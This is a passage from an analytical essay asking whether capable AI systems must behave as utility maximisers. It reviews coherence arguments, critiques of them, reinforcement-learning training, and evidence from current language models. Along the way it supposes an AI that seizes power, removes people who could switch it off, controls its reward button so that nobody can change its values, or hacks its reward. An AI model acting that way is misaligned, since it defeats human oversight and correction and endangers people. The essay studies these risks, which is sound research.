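2. The coin lands heads. She now faces a choice between 1A and 1B. She prefers 1A, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

She ends up with the million she would have had anyway, less two cents. If the coin had landed tails, she would have lost one cent. Leaving the switch alone would have been better either way.

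Both tricks work only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If the player foresaw that she would pay to move the switch back, she would see that the first penny bought her nothing, and she would keep it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has devised more elaborate money pumps, meant to exploit even an agent that knows every offer in advance, but they depend on further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

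### From sure losses to utility functions

The same reasoning applies to trade-offs that people dislike putting a price on. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. He can fund, among other things, a $1 million liver transplant that saves one child or a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save two more people and $900,000 by switching. If no rearrangement of his spending would save more lives, he spends as though he puts a consistent price on a life, apart from complications when an option is too large for his budget.

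If Robert accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, his choices fit any price between those two figures, whether or not he has one in mind. Premise 1 makes the same kind of claim about an AI's outward choices.

The coherence argument then has two steps and a conclusion:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent will follow dominated strategies in some situations.
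2. A sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility.

Yudkowsky qualifies the second step by saying that perfect coherence usually takes too much calculation, so even a very powerful AI may sometimes make choices that lead back to where it started. But if it does so only in ways that people are not clever enough to notice, it will still look coherent to them. He takes a similar view of chess, where an amateur can't see what is wrong with a champion's move.

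### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard theorem about utility functions in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery with one entry. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | A way to break it |
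|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Having no view on whether a jewelled egg is better than a lost wedding album |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | The three cities |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B | Refusing any risk of C, however small |
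| Independence | If X is better than Y, then a chance p of X is better than the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is identical | Choosing 1A and 2B |

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function U such that, for any lotteries X and Y,

X is at least as good as Y exactly when E[U(X)] ≥ E[U(Y)]

Conversely, an agent that breaks any of the axioms has no such function. U is not unique, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

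The theorem relates one description of an agent's preferences to another, but gives no reason to expect that any real agent will satisfy the axioms. The coherence argument uses money pumps, which are not part of the theorem, to supply that reason. Critics have attacked both steps of the argument and its conclusion. The attack on the conclusion does the most damage because it would succeed even if both steps were sound.

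### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, grants that a superintelligent AI would look to us like a utility maximiser. He argues that this tells us almost nothing, because everything looks like a utility maximiser. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be the whole history of the world so far and a the robot's next action, and define

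U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every step, and anything that acted differently would score less, so the robot perfectly maximises U. An agent that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet also perfectly maximises a utility function defined in the same way. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, because it wants nothing that anyone could take from it.

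The taxi traveller's preferences can be coherent in the same way. If her utility function applies to whole histories, she may simply enjoy going from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back. She has not wasted her money, just as people who pay to fly to Paris and back have not wasted theirs. Her preferences create a money pump only if she cares about which city she is in and how much money she has, and not about the route.

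Coherence rules out some behaviour once we know what an agent cares about. Suppose a robot can step left, step right or stand still at each of ten moments, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. If we know only that it maximises some utility function over histories, we can't exclude any of them. Now suppose that each step uses one unit of fuel, and that the robot cares only about where it finishes and how much fuel it has left, preferring more. A sequence with steps in both directions can't be the best, because the robot could have reached the same place with less fuel. This leaves 2,047 sequences, or about 3.5% of the total.

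Shah's objection also affects premise 3 (the optimum), which was plausible for functions like the number of paperclips. The twitching robot maximises its function by twitching as usual, which doesn't require anyone's farmland. A defender has to use the same meaning of "utility function" in both premises. If the term includes functions like the robot's, premise 1 is true but trivial, and premise 3 loses its support. If it includes only functions like the number of paperclips, premise 3 is stronger, but the coherence argument no longer establishes premise 1.

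Shah's point is that intelligence by itself does not imply goals. He agrees that nobody would build a twitching robot, and he expects an AI with an explicit utility function to pursue goals in the ordinary sense most of the time, because a function that someone can write down is likely to be fairly simple. But these are claims about what people build, so they need evidence about people and their machines.

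### Coherence as a pressure

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a 2019 reply, accepts that Shah's argument is sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes in detail what that connection might be.

She points out that Shah's objection is about logical possibility, whereas a forecast is about probability. Coherence may be compatible with every kind of behaviour and still make some kinds much more likely. She also argues that an agent isn't coherent merely because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. An agent whose real, internal preferences conflict has a reason to change.

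Her example is a digital assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It signs up for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, for morning classes they can't attend. An observer could say the assistant valued this exact series of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs these wants differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and adjust itself, it probably will.

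Grace describes three ways in which such a pressure could operate:

- The agent may correct its own preferences.
- Its makers, or the process that selects it, may favour more coherent versions.
- Coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace expects pressure towards coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average, and rarely to turn them into twitching robots. Suppose an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen. After correcting itself, it is much more likely to settle on about twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. It would want much the same things as before and waste less effort getting them. An agent with conflicting preferences makes little progress in any direction, like a company that replaces its chief executive every few weeks with someone who has different plans.

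This seems right, but Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and she notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not stopped people from choosing 1A and 2B. If a system has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it at all, although its makers' preferences and competition might have a similar effect.

She and Shah disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. He says capability alone does not imply goals, and she begins with an agent that already has ordinary preferences about things like money and gyms. Her argument gives such an agent a reason to pursue its preferences more consistently, but it can't show that a capable AI will have such preferences.

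### Agents that decline to compare

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes the first step of the argument, which writers on AI safety had often said was proved by theorems. The page *Coherence theorems* on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, describes their general form: if an agent's behaviour fits no consistent ranking, it must be following a dominated strategy. Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found none that proves an agent must maximise utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

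Yudkowsky had said in a footnote that his examples were only intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist. He thought the real argument was the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. The theorem is roughly that a way of responding to observations avoids being dominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. Thornley replies that Wald's theorem assumes the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid a loss.

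An agent that always chooses something when it has to can still have incomplete preferences. There are two ways to have no preference between a pair of options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because if the egg and the album had the same score, the extra dollar would give the egg a higher one.

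A gap appears to make its owner vulnerable to a money pump:

1. She can have the egg and a dollar, or the album. She has no preference, so she takes the album.
2. She can keep the album or swap it for the egg without the dollar. She has no preference here either, so she swaps.

She now has the egg alone, although she could have had the egg and a dollar. But her preferences did not require her to make both choices. Thornley suggests that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she may not take the egg alone after turning down the egg and the dollar, so she keeps the album. She loses nothing by following the rule, because she did not prefer the egg to the album.

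Thornley also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it turns down A, knowing that it will then choose between B and C. It would not have done this if it preferred A to both. So if it prefers A to B, it does not prefer A to C, and the rule requires it to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But it cannot prefer B to C, because by transitivity it would then also prefer A to C.

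### Does the rule save incomplete preferences?

The rule refers to the past, which is odd for an agent that cares only about where it ends up. Two people might own the same album and have the same preferences, but one turned down the egg plus a dollar to get the album, while the other got it as a present. If someone offers them the egg, the rule lets only the second accept. This oddity isn't a loss, and a capable AI could easily keep a record of its past offers.

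It is also unrealistic to assume that the agent knows all its future offers. Suppose she takes the album, a thief steals it, and she can then choose only between the egg alone and nothing. Both are worse than the egg and a dollar, so she can't obey the rule. Thornley blames such losses on ignorance rather than incomplete preferences. That is fair, because a utility maximiser who chose the album could lose it to the same thief.

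A more serious difficulty arises when an agent can plan for several possible situations at once. Suppose someone wants both apples and oranges but has no view on how many oranges an apple is worth. A coin flip will decide which of two trades she can make: one apple for three oranges, or one orange for three apples. She has a preferential gap in both cases, so she may refuse either trade. But if she plans to accept whichever trade comes up, then on average she gains

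½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1

apple, and by the same calculation one orange. Accepting both trades is therefore better on average for both kinds of fruit than refusing both. If she plans this way, her choices look like those of someone who thinks an orange is worth somewhere between a third of an apple and three apples.

More generally, if an agent can also choose between plans at random, and no available plan would give it more of one fruit on average without giving it less of the other, then its plan maximises some weighted sum of the two averages. In any one problem, a careful planner with incomplete preferences will therefore resemble a utility maximiser. But the weights may be different in the next problem, so no single utility function has to fit everything the agent does. The weights would stay the same if the agent made a single plan for its whole future, which is easier to imagine a superintelligence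 doing than a person.

So Thornley is right that an agent can have incomplete preferences without being open to a money pump, but it doesn't follow that its behaviour would look very different from a maximiser's. In a footnote to *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes Thornley's question, whether an AI would really decide by maximising expected utility, from his own, which is only whether we could usefully model its behaviour that way. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for his purpose, though he doesn't argue this in detail.

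Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They see incomplete preferences as an opportunity to build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally.

### Would a capable AI bother to be coherent?

Bales finds another gap in the first step. Gustafsson's book has money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but nobody has found one for continuity. The nearest thing to one involves an agent that will not accept any risk of some terrible outcome. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of that outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.1% risk or a one-in-a-trillion risk. This looks foolish to most people, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny each time, so it suffers no sure loss. An AI that regarded some disaster as infinitely bad would behave this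 way.

This gap is less damaging than it sounds, since mathematicians can model agents without continuity in other ways, and Bales suggests that researchers could assume continuity to keep their models simple. His objection to the second step is more important. The usual argument for that step is that strong pressure from developers, competition and AI systems themselves will make AIs competent, and so remove any weakness to money pumps. Bales replies that this pressure will lead to improvements where they are useful, and that protection from money pumps may be of little use.

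To run a money pump against an AI, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit them and be able to offer the right trades. People rarely lose money this way compared with fraud, threats and better-informed investors, all of which can also harm a perfectly coherent agent. Developers could use the effort it takes to make an AI coherent for something else, such as making it better at spotting fraud. No computer could do all the calculation needed to choose exactly as an expected utility maximiser would across a detailed model of the world.

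An AI might even have reason to keep its inconsistent preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is designing a successor. It could make the successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would consider a worse outcome.

Bales supports this with examples of successful organisations that are not coherent. Suppose three directors vote on three plans:

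| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A majority of the board prefers plan X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. The board has the same circular preferences as the taxi passenger, even though each director's preferences are consistent. Companies face fierce competition and still let their boards vote. Democracies also reverse their policies when governments change, and they survive. Bales admits that these examples are only suggestive. A defender could answer that boards seldom vote on the same three plans repeatedly, and that a board which did would soon notice the problem.

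That answer fits the weaker claim with which Bales replaces the original. He expects advanced AI to become harder to exploit as it is developed, especially in situations that it meets often or where someone is likely to take advantage of it. It might therefore look like a maximiser in most of its dealings with people, as Yudkowsky also predicts. Bales adds, as Shah does, that we would learn little from this unless we also knew something about the AI's goals. He suggests that researchers might learn more by studying which goals an AI is likely to develop than by refining the mathematics.

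### How much of premise 1 survives?

The coherence argument does not prove that a sufficiently capable AI must be a utility maximiser in any dangerous sense. If the term covers every possible agent, it applies even to a robot that only twitches. Premise 3 requires a narrower sense, and in that sense the conclusion depends on the AI already caring about lasting features of the world, such as the number of paperclips. If it does, the pressure Grace describes is a good reason to expect it to pursue them with less waste as it becomes more capable.

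That pressure weakens as the losses from an agent's mistakes shrink, which is a problem for the forecast of extinction. An agent that wastes a tenth of its resources has a strong reason to change, and its makers have a strong reason to fix it. But if killing everyone would gain an AI as little as Christiano guesses, an AI that overlooked the gain would lose almost nothing, so neither competition nor self-correction would do much to turn it into a maximiser strict enough to pursue that gain. A defender could reply that a superintelligence might correct even tiny losses if doing so took almost no effort.

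Coherence also does not require an agent to have any particular values. An AI that cares about people has the same reason to be consistent as one that cares only about paperclips, and consistency would make it protect people more reliably. The argument therefore does not establish whether training gives an AI lasting goals, or whether those goals include concern for people.

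## Do trained AI systems have a utility function to maximise?

The coherence argument doesn't settle whether real AI systems have lasting goals, which depends on how developers make them. In Yudkowsky's 2016 talk, a programmer wrote the machine's utility function U, and the machine searched for the action with the highest expected score. Nobody writes a utility function for the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so that machine is a poor guide to how developers make real systems.

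### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers start with random weights and an enormous collection of text, which they split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training then repeats four steps:

1. The network takes in a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
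2. The training program looks up the token that really came next and calculates a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave it. The penalty is about 4.6 if p was 1% and about 0.1 if p was 90%.
3. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would reduce the penalty.
4. It moves all the weights a little in the direction that helps.

To produce text, a program picks one of the more likely tokens at random, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. The result is a sample of what a person might have written. None of these steps compares the consequences of different answers.

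Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The model writes several answers to the same request. People, a second model trained on people's ratings, or an automatic check give each answer a score, called its reward. In a simple version of the method, each answer then changes the weights as follows:

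change in weights = step size × (R − b) × (the direction that makes this answer more likely)

Here R is the answer's reward and b is the average reward for answers to that request. Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then b is 0.25, so R − b is 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update makes the two correct answers and the habits of reasoning that produced them more likely, and makes the six wrong answers and the habits that produced those less likely.

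The reward function R is part of the training program. The model doesn't need it as an input, and nobody has to calculate it when a customer uses the finished product. In the 2016 design, by contrast, the machine uses the utility function U every time it acts, and a programmer could replace U without changing anything else. Developers can't do this with a language model, because they didn't build any part of it to serve as its utility function.

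This doesn't refute premise 1 (maximising), which is only about behaviour. Training could produce a network that compares plans by some internal score, without anyone designing it to. But it does mean defenders of the argument have to say where the utility function comes from.

### Does a trained model aim at its reward?

The reward used in training is one obvious candidate for a model's utility function. If a model aimed to maximise reward, a powerful version might seize control of whatever supplies it and ignore the task. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, thinks models are unlikely to have this aim. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

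He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its computations are about rubbish, bins and how to move its arm, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button produces the reward. But it has never earned a reward by choosing a plan because the plan led to reward, so training has not strengthened that way of choosing.

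Turner argues that although training keeps whatever gets the most reward, it doesn't particularly favour agents that want reward, because it equally favours everything that goes along with reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking the goal, seeking red objects and seeking reward equally. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it didn't produce people who care above all about leaving as many as possible.

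Some learning methods provably arrive at the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner explores every option. An agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so the proofs don't apply there. Turner points out that if they did apply to people, anyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug.

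Turner also thinks that a robot that already cared about tidying would avoid pressing the reward button, because it could foresee that rewarding itself would turn it into a machine that no longer tidied. But Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that such an AI would probably still try to control the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, rather than having it plan with a model of the world. Critics object that this leaves out many important agents, including people when they plan. Turner also says that he hasn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Such a model has already been trained on text about reward. He concedes that training on many different tasks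 might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is common to all the tasks, while a skill such as solving mazes is useful in only one. His conclusion is least secure for current language models, the systems people most want to know about, because companies train them first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning on many tasks.

Even if he is right, premise 1 could still be true, because a robot that aims for tidy rooms has a goal in the outside world just as much as one that aims to have its button pressed. The essay counts against the idea that an AI will maximise the function its developers wrote down, but defenders of the argument don't believe that either.

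### Aims that an agent can revise

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions a different assumption, that an AGI's goals would be fixed. In the 2016 design, all the machine's reasoning serves U, and none of it can alter U. But an agent's reasoning may change its goals as well as serve them. For example, someone may take up medicine for the salary, come to care more about the patients, and later decide that research would help more people.

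Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, and no central utility function. Different situations trigger different mechanisms. A hungry person eats freely but remembers their diet when less hungry, and an animal approaching food may run away when it hears a twig crack. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful because competing concerns limit each other and prevent extreme behaviour.

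The usual reply is that an agent will protect its goal, since changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. But this reasoning applies only to an agent that already has a settled goal and judges changes by it. It doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

A better reply is that a goal need not last very long to do permanent harm. Suppose an AI is able to seize power, and that each month there is a 1% chance that it will adopt an aim that leads it to do so. Over ten years, the chance that this happens at least once is

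1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the months are independent. If the AI's other concerns restrained every new aim, as Heylighen expects, the monthly chance might be close to zero. Changeable goals therefore remove one reason to expect extreme behaviour, but they make it harder to rely on an AI that has behaved well so far.

Yudkowsky thinks an agent can have a goal without being aware of it. In a 2021 conversation, he and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn down money. Ngo said that people often don't experience concepts like honour as a means to anything. Yudkowsky answered that this is because people have limited insight into themselves, and that an outside observer could still see how the concept steers them towards certain results.

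### Too many options to compare

Even if training did give an AI a definite utility function, the AI might be unable to maximise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by the economist Modibo Camara. For some simple classes of utility function, an agent can work out its best choices in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a large class of others it can't, so it must either maximise its utility function approximately and sometimes break the axioms of coherence, or obey the axioms and give up even on getting close to its original optimum.

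For example, suppose an agent faces 50 yes-or-no decisions. If the value of each is independent of the rest, it can make 50 separate comparisons. If the value of each may depend in any way on all the others, it may have to compare all 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. With 300 decisions, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Heylighen goes further and calls any realistic utility function "physically uncomputable". With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player faces some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. He argues that an AI could therefore never achieve a goal as broad as removing every obstacle to making paperclips. The obstacles would include rust, termites, floods and sunspots, and the remedies would interfere with each other, since replacing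 wood with metal keeps out termites but the metal can rust.

His chess example is a good reason to doubt this conclusion. Stockfish can't examine all those sequences either, yet it beats every human player. It does what Soares called sorta-argmax, searching a tiny part of the possibilities and choosing a move that looks good. An AI removing obstacles could likewise start with the few that mattered most, and these would include people who could switch it off. The computational results rule out a perfect maximiser, but people could still lose a war to an imperfect one. The results also weaken the claim that the world would end up very close to the optimum, and the forecast of extinction partly depends on that claim.

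Heylighen answers that the shortcut requires a sense of what is relevant. Language models get this sense from human writing, and human values come with it, so he denies that orthogonality applies to them. If someone asks a model to design a system for maximising paperclip production, he says it will look for plausible steps, and he puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh at zero.

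Heylighen's account seems too confident. People have also written murder mysteries and war plans, and a model that predicts text well can write a convincing villain. The account fits the prediction stage better than reinforcement learning. If an automatic check rewards only the final result, training strengthens whatever steps led to it, including steps that no human author would have thought of or approved. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score through a loophole without doing what its designers intended.

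### Wants that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody programs a modern AI's goals, and they think this makes matters worse. In their 2025 book, they argue that developers grow AIs instead of building them piece by piece. Developers understand the process that adjusts the weights, but not what the resulting billions of numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI grown this way to acquire wants that nobody chose.

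The argument has two parts, the first of which is that training for success produces something like wanting. In his 2021 conversations with Ngo, which Soares moderated, Yudkowsky observed that a person can get food in very different environments, so something in the person must, in effect, be searching for movements that end in food. Ngo and Yudkowsky called this kind of goal-seeking consequentialism. People contain only fragments of it, he said, but those fragments are what make their behaviour work. On this argument, an AI that could succeed at many unfamiliar tasks would need something similar.

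The second part is that the wants will differ from what the training rewarded. Yudkowsky said in the same conversation that strong optimisation for one thing produces agents that pursue things that went along with it in the past. For example, a liking for sweetness led our ancestors to energy-rich foods, and people now make sweeteners that contain almost no energy. This is similar to Turner's account of reward, but Turner takes it as a reason to study which kinds of thinking each reward strengthens, so that developers can strengthen good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can do this reliably enough with present methods.

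Ngo suggested that obedience might be as natural a goal for an AI as making paperclips. If developers rewarded obedience across a large amount of data, he expected it to constrain the AI about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains humans. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strongly as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, an instinct people don't have. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them aim at it.

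That reply is stronger for a language model, which has a detailed concept of following instructions before reinforcement learning begins. Developers also inspect and correct their results, which evolution could not do. The comparison with evolution still shows that selecting for something need not produce an agent that wants it, but it gives little idea of how often training will fail to instil a goal the agent already understands.

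Another reason Yudkowsky thought paperclips easier was that a simple goal can produce very complicated behaviour, because an agent that pursues it works out for itself what each situation requires. A book of rules has to cover those situations in advance, which is why bureaucracies are so clumsy. Ngo agreed, and admitted that his original claim, that following rules is a fairly natural way for a mind to work, had been far too general. But the argument counts against long lists of rules more than against a single broad concept such as obedience, because an agent could work out what obedience requires in a new situation just as it works out how to make paperclips.

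### Does the argument apply to today's models?

Defenders also say that the argument concerns only machines that can steer the world as people do, but better. A hand-written program that aims and shoots in a video game is an AI, but its harmlessness is no reason to think such machines would be safe. On this view, a language model that lacks goals is not a counterexample, because it isn't yet the kind of machine that companies are trying to build.

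Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It could do many reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals. Ngo took this as some evidence that an AI could understand the world much better than people while being much less of an agent. He said evolution shaped human brains for surviving and competing, and hardly at all for science, so training a network on science might give it scientific skill without the drive for power.

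Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised a vast number of shallow patterns, and that deeper problem-solving would be harder to separate from goals. As an analogy, he said nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly the same. The system might refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to.

He made an exception for mathematics. He thought it plausible that a machine could prove very hard theorems by combining shallow patterns with a lot of search, so a superhuman mathematician without goals in the outside world would not refute his view. Science worried him more, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and planning an experiment means searching for actions with particular consequences.

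Ngo saw these as matters of degree that depend on training. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never learned to keep a purpose that long. Yudkowsky pointed out that the language model Transformer-XL, which he recalled was trained on passages of about 380 tokens, also worked on passages of about 4,000. Neither found a tenfold extension surprising, but Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold one either.

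Yudkowsky also thought that the first dangerous AI would probably not look exactly like GPT-3, because GPT-3 had no setting that made it search harder. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board and video games, had one. Reasoning models have since narrowed this gap, as they can spend more or less time working through a problem before answering. Companies also now use reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks. GPT-3's harmlessness is therefore weak evidence about today's models, but the argument's defenders also can't dismiss today's models as mere text predictors as easily.

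### What would count against the theory?

If no present model can be a counterexample, it isn't obvious what could be. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this problem in their second conversation by looking back at an older forecast. In 2008, Yudkowsky had debated recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could repeatedly redesign itself to become more intelligent, with the economist Robin Hanson. AI later made rapid progress by a simpler route, as researchers trained larger networks with far more computing power.

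Ngo concluded that a powerful abstraction tends to fit less well when applied to messy reality, and he thought this might also be true of consequentialism. He and Yudkowsky agreed that highly consequentialist AI systems would be very dangerous, but Ngo expected other factors to matter more in the years before such systems existed.

Yudkowsky replied that pointing to messiness is little help unless we can say which way it will push the result. He thought something else had happened before self-improvement did, which didn't make his theory of self-improvement wrong about its own subject. If a company fails because it can't hire programmers, he said, this doesn't refute its theory of how to serve a million users. Ngo answered that a forecast based on such a theory needs the extra premise that nothing else will happen first and make the theory irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed that people should state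 that premise openly. This concession matters for anyone who uses the theory to forecast extinction, because the premise needs evidence that the theory can't supply.

Ngo then asked which successful advance predictions expected utility theory had made. He found it odd that the theory could be used to predict so much about future machines but had produced no new predictions that people could check. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence, because people had reached the Moon even though evolution had shaped them to run around the savanna. He said the theory's predictions look like common sense because people already know them. It predicts, for instance, that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them making it. Ngo replied that it is easy to overestimate how well a theory fits facts that were already known, which is why scientists value new predictions.

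Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions, but natural selection and human beings were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from. People had to reason from those as well as they could, just as someone lost in a forest without a map should still try to work out which way is north. He added that he was less sure of his conclusions than he was that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

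He did make one prediction about AI, which is that a large network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will tend to give weights to features of outcomes and to the different ways events might go. It will then roughly multiply the two kinds of weight when dividing limited resources between conflicting plans. Researchers can test this on models well short of superintelligence by checking whether the more capable ones make such trade-offs more consistently.

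That kind of test is possible only if defenders define the machines they worry about by what those machines can do, such as running a laboratory or a company for a year without help. If a machine did this and showed no sign of maximising anything, that would be strong evidence against premise 1. If "able to steer the world" already means "maximises a utility function", premise 1 is true by definition, and the open question is whether anyone will build such a machine. A defender may also expect the dangerous properties to appear suddenly at some level of ability that no model has reached. This could be true, but then the behaviour of weaker models, good or bad, is poor evidence, and the defender also has less reason to be confident.

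## How much do current models behave like maximisers?

Since 2025, researchers have asked language models about their preferences to check Yudkowsky's prediction about how networks weigh outcomes and probabilities. Others have studied the mistakes models make, the length of the tasks they can finish, and what they do when their instructions conflict with something else they seem to care about.

### Choosing between two outcomes

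In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 outcomes, each about a sentence long, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. A model picks its words partly at random, so they asked most questions ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes, because a model may favour one of the letters.

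They then looked for the utility function that best fitted each model's answers. Because the answers vary, the method treats the utility of an outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0 and a horse a mean of 1, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the horse Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so a program picked out the most informative ones as it went along. These were mostly pairs that it had estimated to be close in utility and whose outcomes it had seldom compared with others.

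If a model's preferences often went round in circles, no set of utilities could predict its answers well. Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities on choices they had not used in the fitting, and the predictions were steadily better for larger models. They also looked for circles of three, like the taxi passenger's cities. Coin flips would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

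The results for gambles come closer to what Yudkowsky predicted. The researchers compared the utility a model gave to a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, the utility it gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates.

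Finally, the researchers asked questions without a list of options, such as which one painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so about 37% of the time.

### Do consistent answers make a maximiser?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* accept that the models' answers are consistent, but say this is a much weaker property than acting to bring about what one prefers. The museum question was hypothetical and tested whether a model gives the same answer in two formats. Many people who would pass such a test about exercise still don't exercise. We would expect consistent answers if premise 1 (maximising) were true of these models, but we would also expect them from a system that had only learned to talk about values consistently.

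Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation. They found that a simple formula could estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, and that it worked better in larger models. The model therefore seems to represent how good an outcome is before it answers. But a model that can predict what people write from what they value would need such a representation anyway. The researchers also found that different models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, and suggest this is because companies train them on much the same text.

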